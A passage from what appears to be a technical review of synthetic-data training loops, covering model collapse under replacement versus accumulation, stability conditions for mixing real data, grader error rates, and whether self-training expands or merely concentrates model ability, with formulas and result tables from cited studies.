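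A developer who accumulates data adds each new batch to all the earlier ones. After t rounds the newest batch is one of t + 1, so its sampling error moves the mean only 1/(t + 1) as far as it would if that batch were used alone. The squared shifts add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1.65.

Mixing means including a fixed share of real data in every training set. If half of each set is the original data, each round halves any deviation from the original estimate.

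The table gives the expected squared error of the mean as a multiple of the first model's error, assuming the width of the curve stays constant. The "growing sample" is as large as the accumulated pool, but all of it comes from the latest model.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace, growing sample | Accumulate | Half original, half new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.0 | 1.56 | 1.33 |
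| 100 | 101 | 5.2 | 1.64 | 1.33 |

Accumulation enlarges the training set and keeps the original data in it, although their share shrinks to 1% after 100 rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the share of real data drops to zero at once when new data replace the old, but only approaches zero when data accumulate.

### When a fixed share of real data is enough

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, extend the analysis of mixing to more complicated models. Each training set combines the same n real examples with λn outputs of the current model. The weight of synthetic relative to real data is thus λ, and the synthetic share is λ/(1 + λ). With unlimited data, the next model's parameters maximise

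average log-likelihood of real data + λ × average log-likelihood of the current model's outputs

Let θ* be the parameters that fit the real distribution best. A model that is already at θ* stays there, because its own outputs also favour θ*. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a model that starts slightly off returns to θ* if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

The other three symbols describe the model and the data:

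- ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model's distribution. It is zero if the model can reproduce the real distribution exactly.
- α measures how sharply the average log-likelihood of real data falls as the parameters move away from θ*. A large α means that real data pull the model back strongly.
- L limits how much the curvature of the log-likelihood can differ between two examples, per unit of distance between them.

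The ratio Lε/α compares the possible mismatch between real and synthetic data with the pull of the real data. Ferbach and colleagues keep these assumptions and prove stability under a weaker condition. If Lε is less than α, it is enough that

λ < α/(2Lε)

Suppose Lε/α is 0.1. The original condition requires λ to be below 0.45, which allows a synthetic share of up to about 31%. The extension allows any λ below 5, or a share of up to about 83%. If the model can represent the real distribution exactly, the original condition still requires the synthetic share to be below one third, while the extension allows any share below 100%.

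The gap comes from how tightly each proof bounds the deviation that survives a round. For ε = 0, Bertrand and colleagues bound the surviving fraction by λ/(1 − λ), and Ferbach and colleagues by λ/(1 + λ). In the bell-curve example, the surviving fraction is exactly λ/(1 + λ).

Both results hold only if the model starts close enough to θ*, and they don't specify how close. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates them may still be stable. The constants are hard to measure in a neural network, and the 31% and 83% only illustrate the formulas.

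Bertrand and colleagues show that, with finite samples, the model stays near θ* with high probability, though it doesn't return to it exactly, and that more data per round brings it closer.

They also fine-tuned a diffusion model, EDM, repeatedly on real and generated images. On CIFAR-10, it remained stable for every λ tested between 0 and 1. On small photographs of faces, it remained stable only for λ below 0.5, meaning that less than one third of the images were generated. Every model they tested diverged when trained only on its own images. The real images were the same in each round, so a loop can be stable without new real data.

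### Replacing against accumulating in experiments

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation on text, molecules and images, without a grader. The text was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories still count as real data here because they came from outside the loop. In each round, the researchers trained a new language model with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch, then used it to generate a dataset as large as the original.

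| Task | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | Test loss rose with every model size | Test loss stayed level or fell |
| Shapes of drug molecules (diffusion model) | Test loss jumped in the first synthetic round, then changed little | Test loss stayed about level over eight rounds |
| Photographs of faces (variational autoencoder) | Test loss rose quickly until all faces looked alike | Test loss rose much more slowly, but details such as glasses disappeared |

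An accumulated pool is larger than a replaced one, so the experiments also included a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grew to match the accumulated pool's size. The story models still got worse, though more slowly, as the bell-curve calculation predicts. Loss fell under accumulation, but some of that improvement could come from extra training, because each model made one pass through its data and later models therefore took more training steps.

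A developer with a fixed computing budget cannot train on an ever-growing pool of data. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares replacement and full accumulation with a third workflow, in which the pool accumulates but each model trains on a fixed-size subset of it. The paper tests all three workflows on fitting bell curves, on kernel density estimation (which builds a smooth distribution from individual data points) and on fine-tuning a language model. Replacement led to collapse in all three tasks. Test loss did not diverge with full accumulation, but it rose gradually with fixed-size subsets, so accumulation protects less well when the developer cannot train on all the data.

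### Why bounded error is not improvement

In the bell-curve table, accumulation limits the error, but every entry is above 1, so no later model is better than the first.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves a limit on loops that receive no outside information after the first dataset. For any estimate computed from the generated data, some estimate computed from the original data alone is at least as good under convex losses, a broad class of error measures. This holds even if the original data stay in the pool. The loop can still improve on a first model that used its data badly, because the theorem compares the loop with the best use of those data.

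An informative grader escapes this limit because it brings in outside information, for example from an answer key.

Fresh real data also add information, but the amount matters. Bakshi and Chakraborty study a model that estimates the probabilities of the next word. Each round replaces the old data with n new examples, of which a share f is fresh real data. If R₀ is the first model's expected squared error, the error after t rounds is

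R_t = R₀ + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − f)² × R_{t−1}

The first term is the new sampling error, and the second is what remains of the old error. With large n, the error settles at about 5.3 times R₀ if 10% of the data are fresh and real, and at 1.3 times R₀ if half are. It can't fall below R₀, because each model learns from only n examples. If the training set grows without limit and f stays above some positive minimum, the error falls to zero.

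The paper also tests a small GPT-2 model trained on film plots from Wikipedia. Perplexity rose sharply when each model was trained only on its predecessor's plots, even though the number of plots grew every round. Accumulating data across rounds prevented most of this increase but brought no improvement. The paper reports an improvement in one run with fresh human-written plots, but it describes these runs inconsistently, so it is unclear what share of human plots produced the gain.

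### How rare can fresh real data become?

A developer who collects text from the web gets human and generated text together, often without knowing which is which. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, model this for a bell curve in several dimensions. Each round adds a batch of n_t examples to the pool, a share f_t of them real on average, and the next model fits the whole pool without distinguishing between them. If N_{t+1} is the size of the pool after this addition, the estimates converge to the true distribution exactly when

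Σ f_t × n_t/N_{t+1} = ∞

Each term in the sum is the share of the new pool that is newly added real data. The error goes to zero if and only if the sum grows without limit.

With batches of equal size, the batch added in round t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. Any constant share of real data in each batch is then enough to reach the true distribution, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The share can also shrink to zero if it does so slowly. A share of 1/ln(t + 2), which is still 11% after 10,000 rounds, shrinks slowly enough, but a share of 1/√t, which is 1% by then, shrinks too fast. With no new real data, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

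Convergence can be far too slow to be useful. If the real fraction f of each batch is above one half, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with purely real data. If f is below one half, the squared error falls only as 1/N^(2f), so halving it takes 32 times as much data at f = 10% and about 10¹⁵ times as much at f = 1%. The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation with 20 initial real examples and batches of 10, it first rose by 25% when 10% of the new data were real.

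Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. FID improved from its starting value whenever the batches contained real images, but more slowly when the real share was smaller. Unlike in the theory, this improvement eventually stopped when the synthetic share was large. Without new real images, FID never improved but stayed bounded.

### A threshold for the human-to-synthetic ratio

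Language models often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes common outputs even more common. Theories based on Gaussian models usually leave out this effect, because they assume that the model samples from exactly the distribution it has learned. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) ask how much human data would counteract it.

Their model has n possible outputs and accumulates human and synthetic data at a constant ratio h, which is 1/λ in the earlier notation. Over many rounds, the distribution θ follows

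dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + h(θ₀ − θ) + training error

Here θ₀ is the human distribution, and τ(θ) is the distribution after the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. T is the temperature. Marchi and colleagues prove that the model stays near an equilibrium if h is large enough. Their condition takes the larger of two expressions, but one of them always dominates, which leaves

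h ≥ (η + 2/(κTθ_min))/δ

The training error in any one probability is at most η, δ is the smallest probability in the human distribution, and θ_min is the smallest probability at the equilibrium. The constant κ comes from the proof and lies between 0 and 1.

Marchi and colleagues measure closeness by the Fisher–Rao distance, arccos(Σ√(p_i q_i)) for distributions p and q. Straight-line distance is misleading when there are many possible outputs. Two models that spread their probability evenly over separate halves of 10,000 outputs share no outputs, but their straight-line distance is only 0.02. Their Fisher–Rao distance is π/2, the maximum.

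They conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. However, their threshold is a sufficient condition and can be far above the amount needed. Suppose there are two outputs, humans produce each half the time, T is 0.5 and there is no training error. The theorem requires more than 16 human examples for each synthetic one, but solving the equation shows that any ratio above 1 brings the model back to an even split. With one human example for every two synthetic ones, the model settles at 79% and 21%. At T = 1, any positive ratio is enough in this example, while the theorem still requires more than 8.

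### Real data in a loop with a grader

When a grader also selects the outputs, real data limit how far the selection can move the model. Ferbach and colleagues extend their K-candidate loop by adding data from a reference distribution, such as real photographs, to each training set:

p_{t+1}(x) = [p_ref(x) + λ × p_t(x) × H(x)] / (1 + λ)

As before, H(x) is the effect of the users' choices. If the loop starts at the reference distribution, the average of exp(r) in every later round exceeds its reference value by at least

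λ/(1 + λ)³ × (K − 1)/K × Var(exp(r))/exp(r*)

where the variance is that of the reference distribution and r* is the highest reward. If λ is also below 1/(K − 1), the distance from the reference stays bounded:

KL(p_t, p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The bound holds because one round of choices can make an output at most K times as common, while the reference data dilute this gain every round. With four candidates (K = 4), λ must be below one third, so less than a quarter of the training set can be synthetic. At λ = 0.1, no output ever becomes more than 1.43 times as common as in the reference.

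Ferbach and colleagues tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1/2, using the classifier's confidence as the reward. The average reward rose and then levelled off, and the ten classes stayed about equally common. Without real images, the same reward had made the classes increasingly unequal.

The protection has a price, because real data hold back useful selection too. In an earlier example, exp(r) was 2 for one output in ten and 1 for the rest, and the better outputs eventually took over. If the real data contain the same 10% of better outputs, the update in the large-K limit gives these final shares:

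| Selected outputs in each training set | Final share of better outputs |
|---|---|
| 33% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

Adding real data has less of a downside when the data are better than the model's outputs. With the grader that accepts 90% of right answers and always accepts one particular mistake, the mistake slowly takes over the model's answers if the loop runs on its own. If a share f of every training set consists of correct answers from outside the loop, the mistake's share of the model's answers settles at 1 − 10f instead. With 5% outside answers, half of the model's answers end up wrong, but with more than 10% the mistake disappears. The required share depends on how much more often the grader accepts the mistake than a right answer, so a developer can't know it without measuring that difference. Outside answers have much the same effect here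 as occasionally using a correct grader.

### Filters that try to recognise real data

If real and generated data arrive mixed together, a developer might train a classifier to pick out the real ones. Suppose it wrongly rejects a fraction e₁ of real examples and wrongly accepts a fraction e₂ of synthetic ones. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that a real share of f before filtering becomes

f(1 − e₁) / (f(1 − e₁) + (1 − f)e₂)

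This is the odds rule with real data counted as the "good" outputs, a TPR of 1 − e₁ and an FPR of e₂. With e₁ at 10% and e₂ at 30%, filtering raises the share of real data from 20% to 43%.

No classifier can be better than the difference between the two distributions allows. If TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, then

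e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − TV

The filter's J is therefore at most TV, which shrinks as the model gets better at imitating real data. At a TV of 0.1, a filter that rejects 10% of real examples must accept at least 80% of synthetic ones, so filtering raises the real share from 20% to at most 22%.

The formula doesn't show which real examples pass the filter, which may reject the unusual ones. Qiao and colleagues studied this problem.

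A filter that raises the share of real data can still make the next model worse. The filter with e₁ = 10% and e₂ = 30% keeps only 42% of the examples. In the next-word model, which discards old data each round, the error would settle at about 2.8 times R₀ without this filter and 3.5 times R₀ with it, unless the developer collects more data to replace the examples it removes. The synthetic examples are useful because they carry what earlier models learned from data that have since been discarded.

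In an accumulating pool, the old real examples remain, so removing synthetic ones does less harm. Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much a perfect filter would help in their bell-curve model. If most new data are real, the benefit stays bounded however large the pool becomes. If 90% to 95% of new data are synthetic and the pool holds a million examples, filtering multiplies the number of real examples the pool is worth by about a thousand.

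## Whether repeated rounds add ability or concentrate it

A self-training loop can stay stable and gain accuracy every round without the model learning to solve anything new. The model may only be giving correct answers more often to problems it already solved occasionally.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes expanding a model's capability from improving its efficiency. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if the trained model can solve some problem the original model could never solve. It improves efficiency if both models can solve a problem but the trained one has a higher pass@1. A single training run can have both effects or neither.

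Taken literally, this definition makes expansion almost impossible. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every finite text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any correct answer. Experiments therefore measure which problems a model solves within a stated number of attempts, and the result can depend heavily on that number.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

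Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 problems, with these invented success rates:

| Problems | Right per attempt, before | Right per attempt, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 familiar | 40% | 80% |
| 30 hard | 3% | 0.5% |
| 20 out of reach | 0% | 0% |

Pass@1 rises from 21% to 40%, while pass@64 falls from 76% to 58%. If the success rate on the hard problems had stayed at 3%, pass@1 would have risen to 41% and pass@64 would have stayed at 76%.

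Performance on the hard problems can fall because most of the training data comes from familiar ones. With eight attempts per problem, a perfect grader accepts about 160 answers to familiar problems and seven to hard ones. The next model therefore mostly learns methods that work on familiar problems, and it may use other methods less. The odds recursion leaves out this effect because it treats each problem separately.

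The 20 problems that the model cannot solve contribute no training examples, and a problem that it solves once in 1,000 attempts contributes almost none. At eight attempts per round, such a problem yields an accepted answer about once in 125 rounds. Until then, the model can improve on it only by learning from other problems.

### A self-graded loop with a flat pass@32

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-grading to grading with an answer key on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in these puzzles either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which people lie. Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. DPO then trained it to prefer solutions it usually judged right over those it usually judged wrong. The training puzzles had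 two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

| Self-graded rounds | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% |

The model solved more puzzles on the first attempt, but hardly any more within 32 attempts. On MATH-500, three rounds of self-training raised pass@1 from 75.8% to 78.3% and left pass@32 at about 94%.

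The self-graded loop improved because the model's judgements were slightly informative. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the untrained model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so J was 0.10. After one round it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong, which raised J to 0.44. A smaller Gemma model started with a J of 0.02 and improved by less than a point at best. The samples are too small to establish a threshold, but they show that a self-grader's error rates can fall during training.

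Grading with an answer key worked better than self-grading. One round with the key gave 46.6%, more than three self-graded rounds did, and adding a round with the key after the self-graded ones gave about 53%. Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of roughly 8 to 13 points between self-grading and outside supervision.

This gap doesn't show that the answer key added ability. Even 53% is far below the 78% that the untrained model reached with 32 attempts, so better labels may just have concentrated the same ability more effectively. Qi and colleagues' pass@32 comparison covers only the self-graded models.

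They also found an exception to the gap. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma that criticised and revised its solutions before training on them reached 52.8%, against 53.6% for the same model trained on unrevised solutions with an answer key. The revisions improved the training material, so the similar scores do not mean that the model's judgements were as accurate as the key.

### A perfect grader and a falling pass@64

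Weak grading can't explain the results in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026). The model, based on Qwen3-4B, was given two examples of how a hidden program changes a string, such as a name or an email address, and had to write a program that did the same. An interpreter ran each program on these and further examples and accepted it only if every output was exactly right. Each round trained the next model only on the current model's accepted programs, with no larger model involved.

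Strozzi repeated the two-round loop with four training seeds. Average pass@8 on 200 easy tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On 200 harder tasks it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8. He reports that the gain shrank on both sets in all four runs. An analysis of a single run had suggested instead that the gain on the harder tasks was growing slightly, from 3.2 to 3.9 points.

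He then compared the starting model with a model after two rounds, giving both more attempts:

| Model | Easy, pass@8 | Easy, pass@64 | Hard, pass@8 | Hard, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the starting model with eight attempts, but the starting model was ahead with 64 in all four runs, on both sets. Strozzi calls this amplification and distinguishes it from compounding, in which gains would accelerate or carry the model past what the starting model could reach with many attempts. Amplification is still useful to a developer who can run only eight attempts.

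Strozzi also reports that the loop did not collapse. Pass@8 never fell back on average, and the number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.8 to 4.1. Quality did not collapse, but the lower pass@64 shows that the model lost diversity across tasks. The program count does not reflect this loss because it covers only tasks the model had solved. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the loss would continue.

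Reinforcement learning can produce the same crossover, as Yue and colleagues reported in 2025, but some of the evidence is thin. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from a run with Qwen3-14B that such training does not expand ability. In that run, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

### Gains that appear without training

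A model's average pass@k can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, for example if it gains five and loses eight others. Researchers therefore also count the problems a model gains and loses, but chance has a large effect on these counts.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can appear to improve through resampling alone. The study sampled 128 answers to each of 60 AIME competition problems from Qwen3-8B, then repeated this without training the model. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first pass, but it solved seven of those in the second. A common rule counts a problem as newly solved if the old model never solved it and the new model solves it at least once. By this rule, the untrained model had gained 28% of its unsolved problems.

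If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128. About a quarter of such problems will therefore look newly solved even if the model has not changed.

Requiring two right answers removed all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues compared 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, this rule still produced a false gain on 5.8% of unsolved problems. They replaced it with a statistical test for each problem, using all 1,408 answers from the 11 evaluations as the baseline and correcting for the number of problems tested. To check this test for false gains, they held out each evaluation in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. The test found no gains.

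### Self-training against an outside teacher

Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, drawing 256 problems per round from the same source for every method. The self-training runs learned from the model's own answers, selected either by majority vote or with an answer key. Another run used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. A comparison run trained on answers from the larger open model gpt-oss-120b that matched the answer key. The filtering methods all kept roughly 200 to 250 answers per round, so the amount of data can't explain a large difference between them.

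Each row below is one training run. The last three columns count the problems on which the model improved significantly, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 attempts.

| Answers from | Selected by | Accuracy, points | Never solved (10) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | Majority vote | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Own model | Majority vote | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
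| Own model | Majority vote | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Own model | Answer key | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Own model | Vote as reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Teacher | Answer key | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher | Answer key | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher | Answer key | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, self-training produced 0 to 2 improvements per run and the teacher produced 8 to 11. In a logistic regression, the teacher raised the odds of a right answer almost seven times as much on these 22 problems as on the others. For self-training with a majority vote, the regression showed no clear extra effect on these problems. The count for the reinforcement-learning run is a minimum, because that model had begun repeating itself endlessly and often ran out of space before it gave an answer.

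The teacher wrote the answers in its method, so the source of the correctness filter is not the only difference between the methods, although Xu and colleagues describe it that way. The most informative comparison is between the teacher and self-training with the answer key, because both used the same key to select answers. The teacher's advantage there must come from what it wrote or from the problems that only it could solve.

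The result does not establish that the teacher enabled the model to solve problems it could not solve before. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the teacher produced improvements on five across its runs and self-training on two, but the difference was not statistically significant. The occasional successes on the other 12 problems are also hard to interpret, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model guessing at random would have about a 75% chance of at least one right answer in 1,408 attempts.

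The model also lost some of its existing abilities during self-training. On a separate set of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, self-training with the answer key raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 60.6%. The model went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on 149 problems, but from mostly succeeding to mostly failing on 106. Repeated evaluations of the model before self-training typically showed ten apparent gains and eight apparent losses by chance.

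These results come from one model family and about 270 training steps that changed only a small set of added weights. Xu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training did not expand ability, but they do not claim that self-training never can.

### What an interpreter adds

In Xu and colleagues' and Strozzi's experiments, self-training could only reinforce answers the model had written itself. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, removed this restriction. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and tried four times to predict what each would print, without writing out any reasoning. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program was run and added to a training pool with its actual output. Each round trained the original model on the whole pool, and the resulting model wrote the next programs.

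The model generates the questions, but the interpreter, which is outside the loop, supplies the right output even if the model would never have predicted it. The interpreter has the same role as the outside labeller in Amin and colleagues' theory, except that it is always right.

Schröder ran the loop four times and tested the models on 2,340 new programs. The table gives average accuracy. For comparison, he also trained the original model once, on programs it had proposed itself.

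| Training | Programs in the pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Trained once | 900 | 12.4% |
| Trained once | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Accuracy doubled over three rounds, although the first round had no clear effect. Training once on 2,100 programs, without repeated rounds, gave three quarters of the gain. The remaining difference of 2.1 points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so it is unclear whether the later models proposed more useful programs than the original model. The gain per 100 new programs fell from about 0.8 points in the second round to about 0.2 in the third.

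Schröder's earlier attempts give some support to the idea that the gains came from the interpreter's answers. When he rewarded the model's own predictions instead of training on the real outputs, scores barely changed. In one series, reinforcement learning added two to four correct answers out of 889 in the first round, and no later step met his criterion for improvement. But the training also differed in other ways, and he considers these experiments too narrow for general conclusions about reinforcement learning.

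Whether the loop added ability depends on what the trained model is compared with. Without reasoning first, the trained model predicts outputs that the original usually got wrong. But when the original model was allowed to reason first, it got at least 47.3% of the new test right, nearly three times the trained model's score without reasoning. The loop may have taught the model to give some answers immediately that it could already work out by reasoning. Schröder found no clear gain from related loops on software-repository tasks or with a 27-billion-parameter agent.

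### Reports of growth in reinforcement learning

In some reinforcement-learning experiments, models reportedly gained new abilities without an outside source of answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites ProRL, a 2025 study of much longer training, which found that abilities kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and plateaued on others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling pass@256 does not rule out new abilities. It followed a fixed group of problems that the original model could not solve in 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. Xu and colleagues point out that this study calculates the effect of chance from a formula rather than measuring it with an untrained model.

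Chance is less likely to explain the results of another of its experiments, which restricted training updates to certain problems based on how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Updates on problems the model never solved raised pass@256 above the original model's level, while updates on easier problems could lower it. This fits the invented example above, in which answers to familiar problems made up 96% of the training data. The narrowing may therefore come partly from the mix of problems, which a developer can change, and not only from training a model on its own outputs.

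*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective and reports higher pass@k than the original model in most settings, even at large k. In one comparison, its model solved three AIME problems that neither the original model nor a GRPO-trained one solved. The 15 correct solutions were very improbable under both other models. Solving three more problems is weak evidence of new ability, since Xu and colleagues' untrained model appeared to gain seven. The low probabilities are better evidence, though a change in writing style could also produce them.

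In *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent over three iterations, the best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the original. This is a large gain in efficiency, but it does not show whether training added new abilities, because a trained model's lead can disappear with more attempts. In Strozzi's experiment, the trained model was ahead at eight attempts but behind at 64.

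Outside help can also be small and targeted. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives the model limited guidance on problems just beyond its reach until it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. The paper reports that the model could then solve more problems, but the new information came partly from the teacher.

### What two or three rounds can show

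Two rounds allow only one comparison between gains to judge whether progress is slowing. In Strozzi's runs on easy tasks, the second gain averaged 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points between runs. With more rounds, performance could have levelled off, kept improving slowly or declined.

Longer experiments have had mixed results. In *SCOPE* (2026), where one copy of a model sets tasks for another, the average score rose by 2.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points over six rounds. If the gains had kept shrinking at the rate seen between the second and third rounds, the score would have levelled off at about 44.5. It reached 44.8 in the sixth round and was still rising.

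Extrapolating from early rounds would also have failed for R-Zero, another method in which a model sets its own problems. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero scored 49.1 on maths after three rounds and 42.9 after five. With a modified method that kept the problems more varied, scores improved in all five rounds. Model size can also matter. In *Tool-R0* (2026), smaller models peaked around the third round, while a three-billion-parameter model was still improving after five.

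Accuracy can also stay level while diversity shrinks. *SQL-Zero* (2026) trained models to write database queries over three rounds of self-play. Accuracy changed little after the first round, but the entropy of the model's choices fell from 0.34 at the start to about 0.06 by the third round. These were single runs, so they do not show whether low entropy caused the plateau.

Even identical loops can fail at different times. Xu and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning version three times on the same problems in the same order, and all three models fell into endless repetition, after one, two and three rounds respectively. With their majority-vote filter, accuracy on the medium-difficulty problems was highest after two rounds, at 60.5%. After the third round, accuracy had slipped to 59.0% and the number of lost problems had risen from 59 to 88.

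Short experiments can show what kind of gain a self-training loop has produced so far, but not its eventual outcome. They are especially likely to miss the gradual loss of diversity under a fixed selection score, which can take dozens of rounds.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

A rise in accuracy over several rounds has at least five possible explanations, and each needs its own comparison:

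| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Luck in sampling | Repeated evaluations of the untrained model |
| More frequent use of existing solutions | The original model with many more attempts |
| More data, not more rounds | One round of training on the same amount of data |
| Answers the model could already work out | The original model with reasoning switched on |
| Information from outside the loop | The same training without the outside answers |

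A test may find no new abilities because it is too insensitive to detect them. In Xu and colleagues' teacher runs, the test did detect gains from the teacher on rare problems, which makes the near absence of such gains from self-training stronger evidence that self-training added few new abilities.

Repeated failures can't prove that the original model is unable to solve a problem; they only limit how high its success rate could be. If the model fails all k attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/k, at 95% confidence. That is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.2% after 1,408. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts at each problem, and the problem would need an answer that the model is very unlikely to guess.

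## Choosing and monitoring graders and data generators

The scores a grader gives in each round of self-training don't show whether the grader is right. To check that, a developer needs trusted labels, which are a more reliable source's judgments of a sample of outputs. The source could be careful reviewers or a slower, more thorough test suite. The developer can use these labels to choose between graders before the loop starts and to notice when the chosen one stops working.

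### Measuring a grader's error rates

The developer samples outputs from the current model, labels each as good or bad, and runs the grader on all of them. The results give estimates of the grader's TPR and FPR. With n₁ good and n₀ bad outputs, all independent, the standard error of J (the typical size of its sampling error) is

√(TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀)

| Labelled outputs of each kind | Standard error of J, if TPR and FPR are near 0.5 | If TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.2 |
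|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 1,250 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

With 1,250 good and 1,250 bad outputs, a measured J of 0.05 is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be luck. A measured J of 0.02 is only one standard error above zero, and a useless grader would score at least that well about one time in six. Qi and colleagues' 50 right and 50 wrong solutions were enough to distinguish a J of 0.44 from zero, but not the initial J of 0.10.

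Good outputs may be scarce. If 20% of answers are right, finding 1,250 right ones means labelling about 6,250. It can be cheaper to label some accepted and some rejected outputs. Suppose the grader accepts a share A of everything, and a share a of the accepted outputs and b of the rejected ones are good. Then

TPR = Aa / (Aa + (1 − A)b)

FPR = A(1 − a) / (A(1 − a) + (1 − A)(1 − b))

In the example with 8,000 maths answers, A is 0.48, a is 0.75 and b is about 0.08. These values reproduce the TPR of 0.9 and the FPR of 0.2. Labels on accepted outputs alone give a but not b, so they aren't enough to calculate J. The standard error formula above doesn't apply to this kind of sample, but repeatedly resampling the labelled outputs gives an estimate of the standard error.

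Several answers to the same problem also provide less information than the same number of answers to different problems. If both samples contain eight answers per problem and verdicts on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, then 2,500 labels provide about as much information as 800 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.02 to about 0.035.

Random errors in the labels make a grader look worse than it is. If 20% of outputs are good and 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured J is about 19% too low. Systematic label errors can do more harm. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automated loop that rewrote the prompt of a contract-review system. A data-loading fault had reversed some human verdicts, so the system's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as mistakes, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

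A developer can use the labelled sample to compare several graders, or several cut-off scores for one grader. The option that performs best on the sample will probably look better than it is, because its result is partly due to luck, so the developer needs to estimate its error rates again on new labels.

Some developers have real training data but no usable grader. In *Let Training Guide Selection*, Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) filtered generated images by whether training on them would push the model in the same direction as training on real photographs. They trained a classifier on images from one of three generators together with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Dropping about a quarter of the generated images this way raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points compared with using them all, while dropping the same number at random changed it by at most 0.3 points.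 Batches that agreed most with the real data produced an early peak in accuracy that did not last, so the method keeps every image in batches with moderate agreement and filters the other batches image by image. Each test was one training run, so it is unclear how the filter would behave over repeated rounds.

### Why one measurement is not enough

Retraining a model changes its outputs, which changes the grader's error rates. In the earlier example of a grader that always misses one mistake, J fell from 0.89 to −0.1 in one round, but retesting the grader on the original labelled outputs would still give 0.89. The developer therefore has to label new outputs from each new model.

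Detecting a change takes more labels than measuring one value. With 200 good and 200 bad outputs per round, a fall in J from 0.7 to 0.6 is only about two standard errors.

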